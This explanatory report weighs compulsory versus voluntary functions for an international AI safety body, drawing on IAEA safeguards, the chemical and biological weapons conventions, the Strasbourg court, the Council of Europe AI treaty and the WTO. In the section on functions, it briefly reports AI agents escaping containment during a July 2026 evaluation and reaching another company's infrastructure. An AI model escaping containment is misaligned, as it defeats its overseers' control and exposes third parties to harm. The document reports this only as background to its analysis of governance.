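# Which functions an international AI safety body should hold: compulsory duties and voluntary cooperation

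## What makes an international duty compulsory, and what an AI body could be asked to do

An international AI safety body would be an organisation of states with tasks concerning the most capable AI systems, such as assessing their dangers, agreeing how developers should test them, or checking that developers and governments keep to what they agreed. In September 2026 more than twenty political leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published by the President of Finland. They urged UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and enable verification, meaning checks by someone other than the party being checked. No existing worldwide body has a mandate to make AI developers or states accept such standards or checks. People disagree about whether a new body would need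 that power, and for which of its tasks.

A compulsory duty is one that a state or company is legally bound to carry out, even if it no longer wishes to. Under voluntary cooperation, a participant may decline or leave without breaking any legal rule. This distinction is legal and can't be used to predict who will behave well, because political pressure can make a voluntary scheme hard to refuse and a binding treaty can go unenforced for decades.

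### Consent, and the Security Council

There is no world legislature, so states make international law themselves, mostly by treaty. A treaty binds its parties, but under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), it creates no duties or rights for any other state without that state's consent.

In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, adopted the first legally binding international treaty on AI. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reported that the negotiators came from the 46 members, the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, and that the parties must ensure that nobody uses AI systems to undermine democratic institutions. Adopting the treaty did not bind any state, because each state still had to sign and then ratify it. A state that never does so has no duties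 under the treaty, however large its AI industry.

Many treaties also let a party withdraw its consent and leave lawfully by giving the required notice. So a treaty duty is usually compulsory only from the time a state joins until its lawful exit takes effect. During that time, the duty binds new governments too, and Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a party from using its own national law as an excuse for not complying.

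The main exception is the UN Security Council. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, every member agrees to carry out the Council's decisions, so a decision can bind a state that opposed it or had no seat on the Council at the time. Strictly, this is also consent, but states give it once, in advance, when they join the UN. The Council could in principle find that a dangerous AI project threatens international peace, and could then order states to act against it. But such an order needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members. The United States and China, which BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* described as the two nations leading the AI race, are both permanent members, so either can veto any order aimed at itself or its own companies.

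### How a duty reaches a company

Most frontier models come from companies, which do not join treaties. Normally, a treaty obliges the state to regulate, the state's own law then obliges the company, and a domestic regulator or court can punish the company if it does not comply.

Luo (2026) works through this route for the cloud providers that rent out computing power. General international law can require a state to exercise due diligence, which roughly means taking reasonable care that activities under its control do not seriously harm other states. Luo proposes that states meet this duty by regulating providers, for instance by making them identify customers and preserve records, and does not claim that the providers carry the duty themselves. The burden would grow with the severity and likelihood of the harm, the provider's knowledge, its control over the infrastructure, and its leverage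 over the customer. A proposal by Trager and colleagues (2023), summarised in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), also works through states. An International AI Organisation would certify that states meet oversight standards and leave oversight of the companies to their governments.

The domestic step is the weak point. A state can ratify a treaty and never pass the laws to implement it, or pass them and never enforce them, and the international body can raise the failure only with the state.

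National law, for its part, needs no treaty to reach a company. The EU's AI Act binds companies and carries fines, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes. Governments can also move very fast. In June 2026 a US directive required the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

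In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected to the September call on the grounds that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could hold the leading companies to account now under existing laws. This is a strong point about companies within reach of those two legal systems, but it doesn't address developers elsewhere or a government that would rather not restrain its own leading companies.

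### Obligation, precision, delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (2000), by the political scientists and lawyers Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and colleagues, measures a rule's legal force on three scales, only one of which is how binding it is. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds an actor, so that others may judge its conduct under international law. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires or forbids. Delegation is how much authority third parties have to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes about it and perhaps make further rules. The three vary independently, so a treaty clause can bind parties to take "appropriate measures" while specifying very little, and an engineering standard can be exact without being binding.

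Precise rules are particularly hard to write for AI because the meaning of "frontier" keeps changing. A rule needs a test that an inspector can apply, and the usual candidate is compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two reasons for choosing compute: it is measurable, and only a few companies have enough of it. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations that a computer performs.

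*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), though, cites estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. On that trend, a model that needed $100 million of computing would need $10 million two years later and $1 million after four. Part of the fall comes from cheaper chips and part from better methods, which also reduce the number of operations needed. So a rule that covers only training runs above a fixed number of operations will eventually miss models as dangerous as those it once covered. The alternative is a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which extra duties begin. It avoids this problem, but someone has to test each model to find out whether it has reached that level. Either way, the treaty has to delegate authority to some person or office to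 revise the number or judge the test.

For comparing institutions, four plainer questions serve better:

- May a state stay out?
- Are members bound?
- Does anyone check?
- What follows a breach?

States join by consent, and the consequences of staying out can range from none to losing a market. Whether members are bound depends on precision as well as obligation, since a duty too vague to breach binds them in name only. Checking compliance and punishing breaches both involve delegation, but a body may have inspectors and no penalties.

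An international body's rules can be binding or voluntary whether it deals with security or economics. The World Trade Organization's trade rules bind its members, while the Wassenaar Arrangement, a security body through which states coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods (goods useful for both peaceful and harmful ends), is voluntary.

The Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, of 9 November 2026, is a good case for testing the four questions. The text published by the Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine heads of state or government and nine companies as signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Signing was voluntary, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories "commit" to measures including mechanisms to shut down models within a developer's control, even during training.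 These are political promises, and the safety standards remain those that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. Outside evaluators are to check models, but developers promise to support them only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration attaches no consequence to a breach. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks means of enforcement, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, pointed out that it contains no shared risk limits.

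One of those answers could change without a treaty. Later that month, at a UN summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, French President Macron argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the Paris principles (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). A company that stayed out would then lose sales, though the declaration would be no more binding than before. At the same summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk within a year, with "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He left open whether the framework should be binding.

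### The functions on offer

Two surveys from 2023 set out what an AI body might do. Ho and colleagues list eight tasks. Four concern science and technology: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and spreading access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping states implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips and models. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models. They separate scientific consensus-building, which gives states a shared picture of the facts, from political consensus-building, which helps states agree on a response.

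The two lists largely overlap, and both fit under five functions. The match is approximate because one list classifies tasks and the other classifies institutions. "Model weights" in the table are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model.

| Function | Tasks in Ho and colleagues | Models in Maas and Villalobos |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment and incident reporting | Build consensus on opportunities and risks; support safety research | Scientific consensus-building; international joint research |
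| Standards and testing | Set safety standards; support implementation; monitor compliance | Political consensus-building and norm-setting; coordination of policy and regulation; enforcement of standards |
| Control of chips and model weights | Control inputs; monitor compliance | Enforcement of restrictions |
| Stopping a project | (no separate task) | Stabilisation and emergency response |
| Sharing benefits | Develop frontier AI; distribute and enable access | Distribution of benefits or access; international joint research |

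Ho and colleagues do not list halting a project that has gone wrong as a separate task. Neither list has a separate entry for incident reporting, though Maas and Villalobos describe a proposal by Mulgan and others for a Global AI Observatory that would keep a standardised database of incidents. Three years later, after OpenAI's agents escaped containment during a July 2026 evaluation and reached the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face, the September call and the Paris Declaration both included incident reporting among their main requests.

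Ho and colleagues also matched each task to the purposes it serves. In their view, standard-setting and help with implementation serve to harmonise regulation and make development safer, but not to manage geopolitical rivalry. They give a plain "yes" for managing rivalry only to monitoring compliance and controlling inputs. A suspicious state would most want its rivals to accept these tasks and would least like to accept them itself. They are also the least developed tasks. In 2023 Ho and colleagues found little international oversight or certification, and the only input controls they could point to were export controls on chips and chip-making equipment by the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Controlling inputs also limits beneficial uses, because AI is unusually dual-use. The abilities that help chemists discover drugs can also help someone reinvent a dangerous chemical.

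States need not give all five functions to one organisation, or give them the same legal force. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) models risk classification on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) scale for nuclear events, the tracing of AI-generated content on ISO and IEC standards, and cross-border policing on the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. States use the nuclear scale voluntarily, and ISO standards are binding only when a law or contract adopts them, but the Budapest Convention is a treaty that binds its parties. In a 2024 paper, the Carnegie Endowment predicted this kind of patchwork. It judged binding conventions impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term, and expected states to begin with declarations and shared norms.

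### Which issues need handling between states at all

Every international arrangement has drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several, including a loss of sovereignty, less room for countries to try different rules, and long negotiations between governments that want different things. So it makes sense to ask whether a function needs to be international before asking whether it needs to be compulsory.

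*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) offers a test built on four reasons for states to act together: cross-border harm, regulatory arbitrage, uneven capacity and interoperability. Cross-border harm occurs when a model trained in one country does damage in another. Regulatory arbitrage means moving to wherever the rules are lightest, which the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* compares to merchants docking a few miles along the coast to escape a king's tax. Uneven capacity means that some governments cannot examine a model or respond to an incident at all. High-income countries have about 500 incident-response teams and low-income countries have six, according to a UN official's figures in *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, from the Romanian agency Mediafax. Interoperability is the ability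 of different countries' rules to work together. Without common technical standards, *Position* (2026) warns, one jurisdiction may class a system as low risk and another as high risk, so that its developer pays for two assessments.

Dennis and colleagues applied these reasons to nine policy areas in data, compute and models. They found strong benefits from international handling of compute-provider oversight, model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk-management protocols and content provenance (tracing whether a picture or text came from an AI). They found weaker benefits for mitigating bias, and lower or mixed benefits for privacy, data provenance (where training data comes from) and chip distribution. The result for chips is surprising because many proposals for an AI body begin with them.

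A high score on this test is a reason to cooperate, but it isn't enough to justify compulsion. The four reasons differ in how far they support compulsion. Suppose a testing rule costs a country 10 and prevents harm worth 6 at home and 8 abroad. The world gains 4 from the rule, but the country loses 4. The country will not act on its own, and if it promises to act, it will have a continuing temptation to cheat. Arbitrage makes this worse, because companies that leave for a laxer neighbour raise the country's cost above 10. A binding duty, with someone to check compliance, is useful in these conditions.

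Countries usually have little to gain by quietly abandoning an interoperability standard. If two countries want to recognise each other's test results, both benefit from using a common format. They may still disagree over whose format to adopt, and *Position* notes that a badly chosen standard can shut out small firms and firms from poorer countries. Countries with less capacity need money, training and access, which governments with too few experts will usually accept without being required to.

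A single function can involve all three kinds of problem. In model evaluation, agreeing on a method is a problem of interoperability, and lending testers to a country that has none is a problem of capacity. Getting a developer to hand over a model before release, when neither the developer nor its government is willing, is a problem of cross-border harm, and a voluntary request may well go unanswered.

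## Bodies with compulsory duties for security and rights

People who want inspectors for AI often point to the IAEA. Its safeguards are the declarations, accounting and inspections it uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Most of them rest on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. States that join without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, in return for promised access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty exempts the five nuclear powers it recognises, which are also the permanent members of the Security Council, from these requirements, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. An AI treaty with the same exemption would leave out the United States and China.

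### From a declaration to the Security Council

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the template for each state's agreement with the agency. Under it, the state does the bookkeeping by dividing its nuclear industry into "material balance areas" (such as a reactor or one part of a fuel plant) and reporting the nuclear material that each area holds, receives and sends out. The state also gives the agency the design of each plant so that the agency knows where to measure. Inspectors then compare the reports with the plant's own records, count and weigh items, take samples, and check the seals and cameras they left on earlier visits.

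The accounts come down to one sum for each area and period:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

If a plant opens the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 520 kg, it should close with 80 kg. If inspectors find only 78 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen the 2 kg, or the difference may come from measurement error and residue in the pipes, so the agency has to state how accurate its figure is. This uncertainty is a serious problem in very large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1%, its accounts alone cannot rule out a loss of 80 kg. Seals and cameras partly make up for this.

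The agency uses a "significant quantity" to decide how much missing material matters. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines this as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium it is 8 kg, so the 80 kg above would be ten significant quantities. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is the amount that contains 25 kg of that isotope.

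The calculation also uses the glossary's estimates of how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each kind of material into metal parts for a bomb. The agency sets a detection goal for each with these times in mind, and uses the goals to decide how often inspectors should come, as the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center explains. The last column below gives the agency's traditional goals.

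| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Traditional detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

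Inspectors therefore need to visit a store of separated plutonium far more often than a store of ordinary reactor fuel. The agency can now vary its effort from state to state, and it does less at some facilities in countries where it has found no sign of hidden activity.

These numbers are partly political. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium where the IAEA uses 8 kg. Adopting the lower figure would require the IAEA, which Moore describes as chronically underfunded, to inspect about twice as often. The table has another weakness. A state that already has plutonium metal could make bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, so a monthly inspection might come weeks too late.

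This kind of accounting works for things that can't be in two places at once, such as AI chips, but not for model weights, which someone can copy without anything going missing.

The agency's work is mostly routine, and each year it draws a conclusion for each state. According to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, Director General Rafael Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the year before, at over 1,400 facilities. He also said the agency had drawn conclusions for 179 states.

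If something looks wrong, the Director General reports to the Board of Governors, which reserves 13 of its 35 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The Board can call on a state to act without delay, even during a dispute. It can do so without proof that the state took material for a bomb, if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify" that nothing has gone missing. A state can take most disputes about its agreement to binding arbitration, but not a dispute over that finding. An AI inspectorate would probably need similar powers, since a developer that blocks access also prevents anyone from proving what it did.

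The agency's power to punish is much weaker. It can withdraw technical help and suspend a member's privileges. For anything more, the Board reports the state to the Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force unless a permanent member vetoes it.

### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council uncovered a large secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The country had a full safeguards agreement while the programme was under way, and the IAEA had been carrying out inspections under it. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, a site that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. The IAEA later acknowledged that its system had focused mainly on what states declared.

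In 1993 the agency started a reform programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. It could make some of the changes under its existing powers. Others needed new legal authority, so in May 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol for states to adopt. A state with the protocol has to report on much more, including uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that can reveal tiny traces of nuclear material.

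It took six years after the discovery in Iraq to agree on a text, and each state still decides whether to accept it. By mid-2026, according to the European Union, the agency had reached its "broader conclusion" for 75 states, meaning it had found no sign of diverted material or hidden nuclear activity anywhere in those countries. It was still evaluating another 63 states that had the protocol in force. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021.

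Updating a much smaller rule has been just as slow. In 2005 the Board decided that an old exemption for states with very little nuclear material was a weakness in the system. At the end of 2024, 15 states still had the exemption, and the IAEA could only stop drawing conclusions about them and offer to help them change their agreements. An AI treaty would face this problem more often, because the technology changes faster. If every revision needs each state's consent, the strictest rules will apply only to the states most willing to accept them.

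In North Korea, the inspectors did catch a false declaration. In 1992 the government claimed it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times. The agency asked to see two undeclared sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended that decision for almost a decade, then expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal again the next month. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

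The NPT lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Under the IAEA's template, a safeguards agreement lasts only while the state is a party to the NPT, so a state that leaves the treaty also ends its duty to accept inspectors under that agreement. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists being ready to return to North Korea "if and when requested" among the agency's aims.

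Iran has stayed in the treaty but kept inspectors out. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and in 2006 the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits and close monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran gradually stopped complying with it.

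On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, because it had never explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi replied in an IAEA (2025) statement that a national law could not create obligations for the agency and that the safeguards agreement remained in force. By November 2025, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, according to the IAEA (2025).

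Then a new war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear facilities were again among the targets (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). In July, DiCarlo told the Security Council that the agency had reported no field checks in Iran at all (DiCarlo, 2026, *USG DiCarlo urges constructive engagement towards peaceful resolution of Iran nuclear issue*). In November, inspectors had visited only one site in the previous quarter, the undamaged Bushehr power plant, and Iran had not let them into the bombed sites since June 2025 (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

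The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% before the first attacks. At 60% enrichment, that amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or roughly ten significant quantities. Nobody outside Iran knows how much survived.

The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany, maintains that the IAEA's statute obliges the Board to report a finding of non-compliance to the Security Council. Yet the Board repeatedly delayed its report to give Iran time. It voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after the finding, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, judged the Council unlikely to act, because Russia and China support Iran and have vetoes. The Council's members also disagree about which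 sanctions are in force. In the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, the transcript of a Council meeting, the British delegate insists that Britain, France and Germany lawfully restored the old sanctions, while China's delegate treats the Council resolution behind the 2015 deal as expired.

Iran blames the standoff on the attacks, which points to a serious problem for any inspection system. A government that expects an attack has reason to fear telling foreigners exactly where its most valuable facilities are, and this would apply to data centres too. The earlier inspections were still useful, because inspectors measured most of the uranium before the bombing, so other governments know how much to ask about.

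### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans all 193 of its parties from keeping chemical weapons. They must declare any stocks and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed the convention, and Israel has signed but not ratified it.

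For AI, the most useful part of the Chemical Weapons Convention is probably how it treats private industry. It sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. The first covers nerve agents and other substances with almost no peaceful use, the second covers chemicals with limited commercial uses, and the third covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. National laws require companies to report production above certain amounts, and governments pass these reports to the OPCW, which picks plants to inspect. Before the Covid pandemic, it carried out about 240 of these routine inspections a year. Inspectors and the host government agree on ways to protect trade secrets during a visit. The main American chemical trade association supported the treaty, which shows that a powerful industry doesn't always oppose inspection.

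Routine visits only cover declared plants. If a party to the convention suspects a secret site, it can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory. The accused state is not allowed to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused state can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over which rooms inspectors enter, but it must make a reasonable effort to show that it is complying.

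Challenge inspections are on paper a much stronger power than the IAEA has, yet no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years. A government that requests one may have to reveal how it learned about the site, will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and may expect the accused state to request an inspection in return. The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some states from cheating, but with no requests to study, there is little evidence either way.

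The Chemical Weapons Convention's clearest success is the destruction of declared weapons. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile, which was also the last of the about 72,000 tonnes that states had declared to the OPCW. Inspectors verified the destruction, though it finished eleven years after the treaty's final deadline.

Verifying declared stocks does not show that a state has declared everything. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to strike. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. Chemical attacks continued. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for several of them, but it ended in 2017 after Russia vetoed an extension. The convention's parties have no veto, and in June 2018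 they voted by 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify who was responsible for attacks in Syria. Its investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for several. In April 2021 the parties suspended Syria's voting rights in the organisation, a mild penalty for using chemical weapons. Inspectors got much better access only after the Syrian government fell in December 2024.

A single permanent member could end the investigation in the Security Council, but the same member was outvoted in the OPCW in 2018. An AI body whose members can decide by majority to investigate could therefore at least establish what happened, even when the Security Council cannot agree on a penalty.

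The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its parties from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The ban is binding, but the convention has no inspectors. Parties voluntarily exchange information each year, consult each other about suspicions, and can complain to the Security Council. Russia complained in 2022 with allegations about laboratories in Ukraine, but only China joined it in voting for an investigation.

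The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and was one of the three governments that received other states' ratifications. At about the same time, it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme into the largest in history, with tens of thousands of staff, many of them at Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the government blamed the deaths on bad meat. The deception began to fail only in 1989, when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

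Wasil and colleagues conclude that the lack of verification has undermined the convention, and that an AI agreement will probably need strong verification too. The Soviet case shows that a binding promise is not enough, but it doesn't show that inspectors would have found the programme. A biological weapons plant can look like a vaccine factory, and a few vials are enough to rebuild a destroyed stock. In the 1990s states negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected it in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspections would catch cheats and partly because they might expose its drug companies' secrets. AI developers could raise the same objections to inspections.

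Hidden programmes have often first been exposed by events or people outside the inspectorate. Iraq's was exposed after it lost a war, Iran's by an opposition group, and the Soviet Union's by a defector. The main exception is North Korea, where the agency's own samples revealed that the declaration was false. An AI inspectorate would therefore benefit from secret reporting channels for employees and the right to act on information from governments.

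### A court that individuals can use

Anyone who believes that a member state has violated their rights under the European Convention on Human Rights can apply to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, usually after trying the national courts. The court therefore doesn't depend on governments, which are often reluctant to accuse each other, to start a case. Victims have a strong reason to complain themselves. About 60,000 applications were waiting at the end of 2024.

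Before November 1998, a state could be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights without accepting the court's jurisdiction or letting individuals complain. Protocol 11 then made both compulsory. A state must now join the convention to be a member of the Council of Europe.

The court's final judgments bind the state concerned, but the court has no police to enforce them. A Committee of Ministers, on which every member government has a seat, checks whether the state has paid any compensation the court awarded, put things right for the victim where possible, and changed the law or practice that caused the violation. If a state refuses to comply, the committee can send the case back to the court by a two-thirds vote. It has done this over Azerbaijan's imprisonment of the opposition politician Ilgar Mammadov and Türkiye's imprisonment of the philanthropist Osman Kavala. The court ruled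 against Türkiye for a second time in July 2022, and three years later Kavala was still in prison.

At the end of 2024, about 3,900 judgments were awaiting full execution. The figure includes recent judgments and cases in which a government has paid the victim but not yet changed its law, so governments were not necessarily defying all of them. But some judgments have been waiting for more than a decade, typically because the remedy is expensive or unpopular, such as rebuilding prisons or reforming the courts.

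The committee's last resort is to expel a state from the Council of Europe. The organisation expelled Russia in March 2022 after it invaded Ukraine, and Russia stopped being a party to the human rights convention that September. The court can still rule on what Russia did before then, and more than 17,000 applications were pending at the time. One of them led to an early judgment on AI. In 2019 Moscow police used facial recognition to find Nikolay Glukhin, who had travelled on the metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. In July 2023 the court ruled that Russia had violated his privacy and his freedom of expression. Russia had already passed a law against carrying out such judgments. Expulsion upheld the organisation's standards, but it left about 140 million people without the court's protection against future violations.

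The court hears complaints only against states, though it can hold a state responsible for failing to control a company. In 1999 someone posted a sexual advertisement in the name of a 12-year-old Finnish boy on a dating site. The internet provider refused to identify the poster, and Finnish law gave the police no way to compel it. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008) the court ruled that Finland had violated the boy's right to privacy by leaving this gap in its law. Someone could in principle bring a similar claim against a government that failed to protect its citizens from an AI company. But judgments usually come years after the harm, as Glukhin's did, so a court like this is far better suited to unfair or intrusive uses of AI than to a model that might cause a catastrophe.

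### The Framework Convention on AI

The Framework Convention, the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI, is much weaker than the court. Its parties must make sure public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have to provide for transparency, accountability, equality and privacy, give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights, and require risk assessments. They must also consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but they don't have to impose one.

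The duties differ for private companies. A party must apply the treaty to companies that act on behalf of a public authority. For all other companies, it can either apply the treaty's specific duties or address the risks through "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. Most frontier models come from companies in this second group, so one party could comply through detailed legislation and another through much looser measures.

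The exemptions matter even more for AI safety. A party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, although it must still respect its other obligations under international law. The treaty does not cover national defence. Nor does it cover most research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with rights or democracy. The treaty therefore does not stop a company from training a dangerous model and keeping it in its own data centre. By contrast, the Strasbourg court reviews security measures. In 2021, in *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom*, it found that Britain's mass interception of communications had lacked adequate safeguards against abuse.

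Follow-up consists mostly of reports, in which each party must describe what it has done. The first is due within two years of joining, and others follow at intervals. The parties also discuss the treaty at a regular conference, and each sets up its own national oversight. Parties that disagree about what the treaty means negotiate. The treaty has no inspectorate or court, and individuals cannot complain to any international body under it. People in the Council of Europe's member states can still complain to the European Court of Human Rights under the older convention, which will be the stronger route for many violations involving AI.

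The treaty opened for signature in September 2024. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from Council of Europe member states. A year later it had more than a dozen signatories, including the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but it still had too few ratifications to be binding.

### The four questions

In the table, "bound" describes states that have joined an agreement and not left it. The Framework Convention's row describes its terms as they apply once it is in force.

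| Body or treaty | May a state stay out? | Are members bound? | Does anyone check? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards under the NPT | Yes, and members may leave on three months' notice | Yes, but the five recognised nuclear powers need not accept safeguards, and the Additional Protocol is optional | Yes: IAEA inspectors, if the state lets them in | A report to the Security Council, where a veto can block sanctions |
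| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes; four states have not joined | Yes, with the same ban for all | Yes: OPCW inspectors at declared sites, and elsewhere if another party requests it | Loss of voting rights; referral to the UN in serious cases |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes | Yes | No standing inspectorate | Consultation, or a complaint to the Security Council |
| European Court of Human Rights | Only by staying outside the Council of Europe | Yes, including by the court's judgments against them | Yes: judges, when a victim or another state complains, then the Committee of Ministers | Compensation and changes to the law; expulsion as a last resort |
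| Framework Convention on AI | Yes | Yes, with a choice over private companies and exemptions for security and research | Only national oversight, and reports to the other parties | Negotiation between the parties; no set penalty |

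## Bodies that grow by voluntary membership, markets and influence

No country has to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets the rules for most international trade, but it had 166 members by the end of 2025, largely because staying out is expensive. Several other bodies gain influence in a similar way. They cannot order a government to take part, but governments follow their rules to get into a market, to keep foreign banks and airlines doing business with them, or to obtain technology and money.

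### Rules as the price of a market

A country applying to the WTO negotiates with a working party that any existing member can join. The applicant explains its trade laws and bargains over tariffs with each member that asks, and it must offer every member whatever it concedes to one. Members normally approve the final terms by consensus, so a large trading partner can hold out for more. China negotiated for 15 years before joining in December 2001, on terms stricter in several respects than those of older members. China says it reviewed about 2,300 national laws and regulations.

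Tang and Wei (2009), in *The Value of Making Commitments Externally*, found that joining the World Trade Organization raised growth and investment for about five years, but only in countries that had gone through demanding negotiations. This suggests that the conditions of entry contributed to some of the gains. It does not show that countries kept every promise, and the United States still accuses China of helping its state-owned companies in ways its commitments were supposed to end.

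Joining the WTO is voluntary, but its rules bind every member until it leaves, which requires six months' notice. No member left in the WTO's first 30 years. If one member accuses another of a breach and talks fail, a panel of experts rules on the complaint. The ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, votes against it. If the loser refuses to comply, the winner may retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's exports.

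The injured country imposes this penalty itself, so the penalty has little effect unless that country has a large market. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against US restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators capped its retaliation at $21 million a year. This was far too little to put pressure on the United States, which did not comply.

Originally, the losing side could appeal to a seven-member Appellate Body. The United States complained that its members were imposing obligations that governments had never accepted, and blocked new appointments, which require consensus. Since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear appeals, so a loser can stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing. Indonesia did this in 2022 after losing a case about its ban on nickel ore exports, and the United States did it in January 2023 after panels rejected its claim that national security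 justified its steel and aluminium tariffs. More than 50 WTO members, including the EU, China and Japan, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

Governments would probably use the national security defence even more often under an AI agreement, because many of them see advanced models as military assets.

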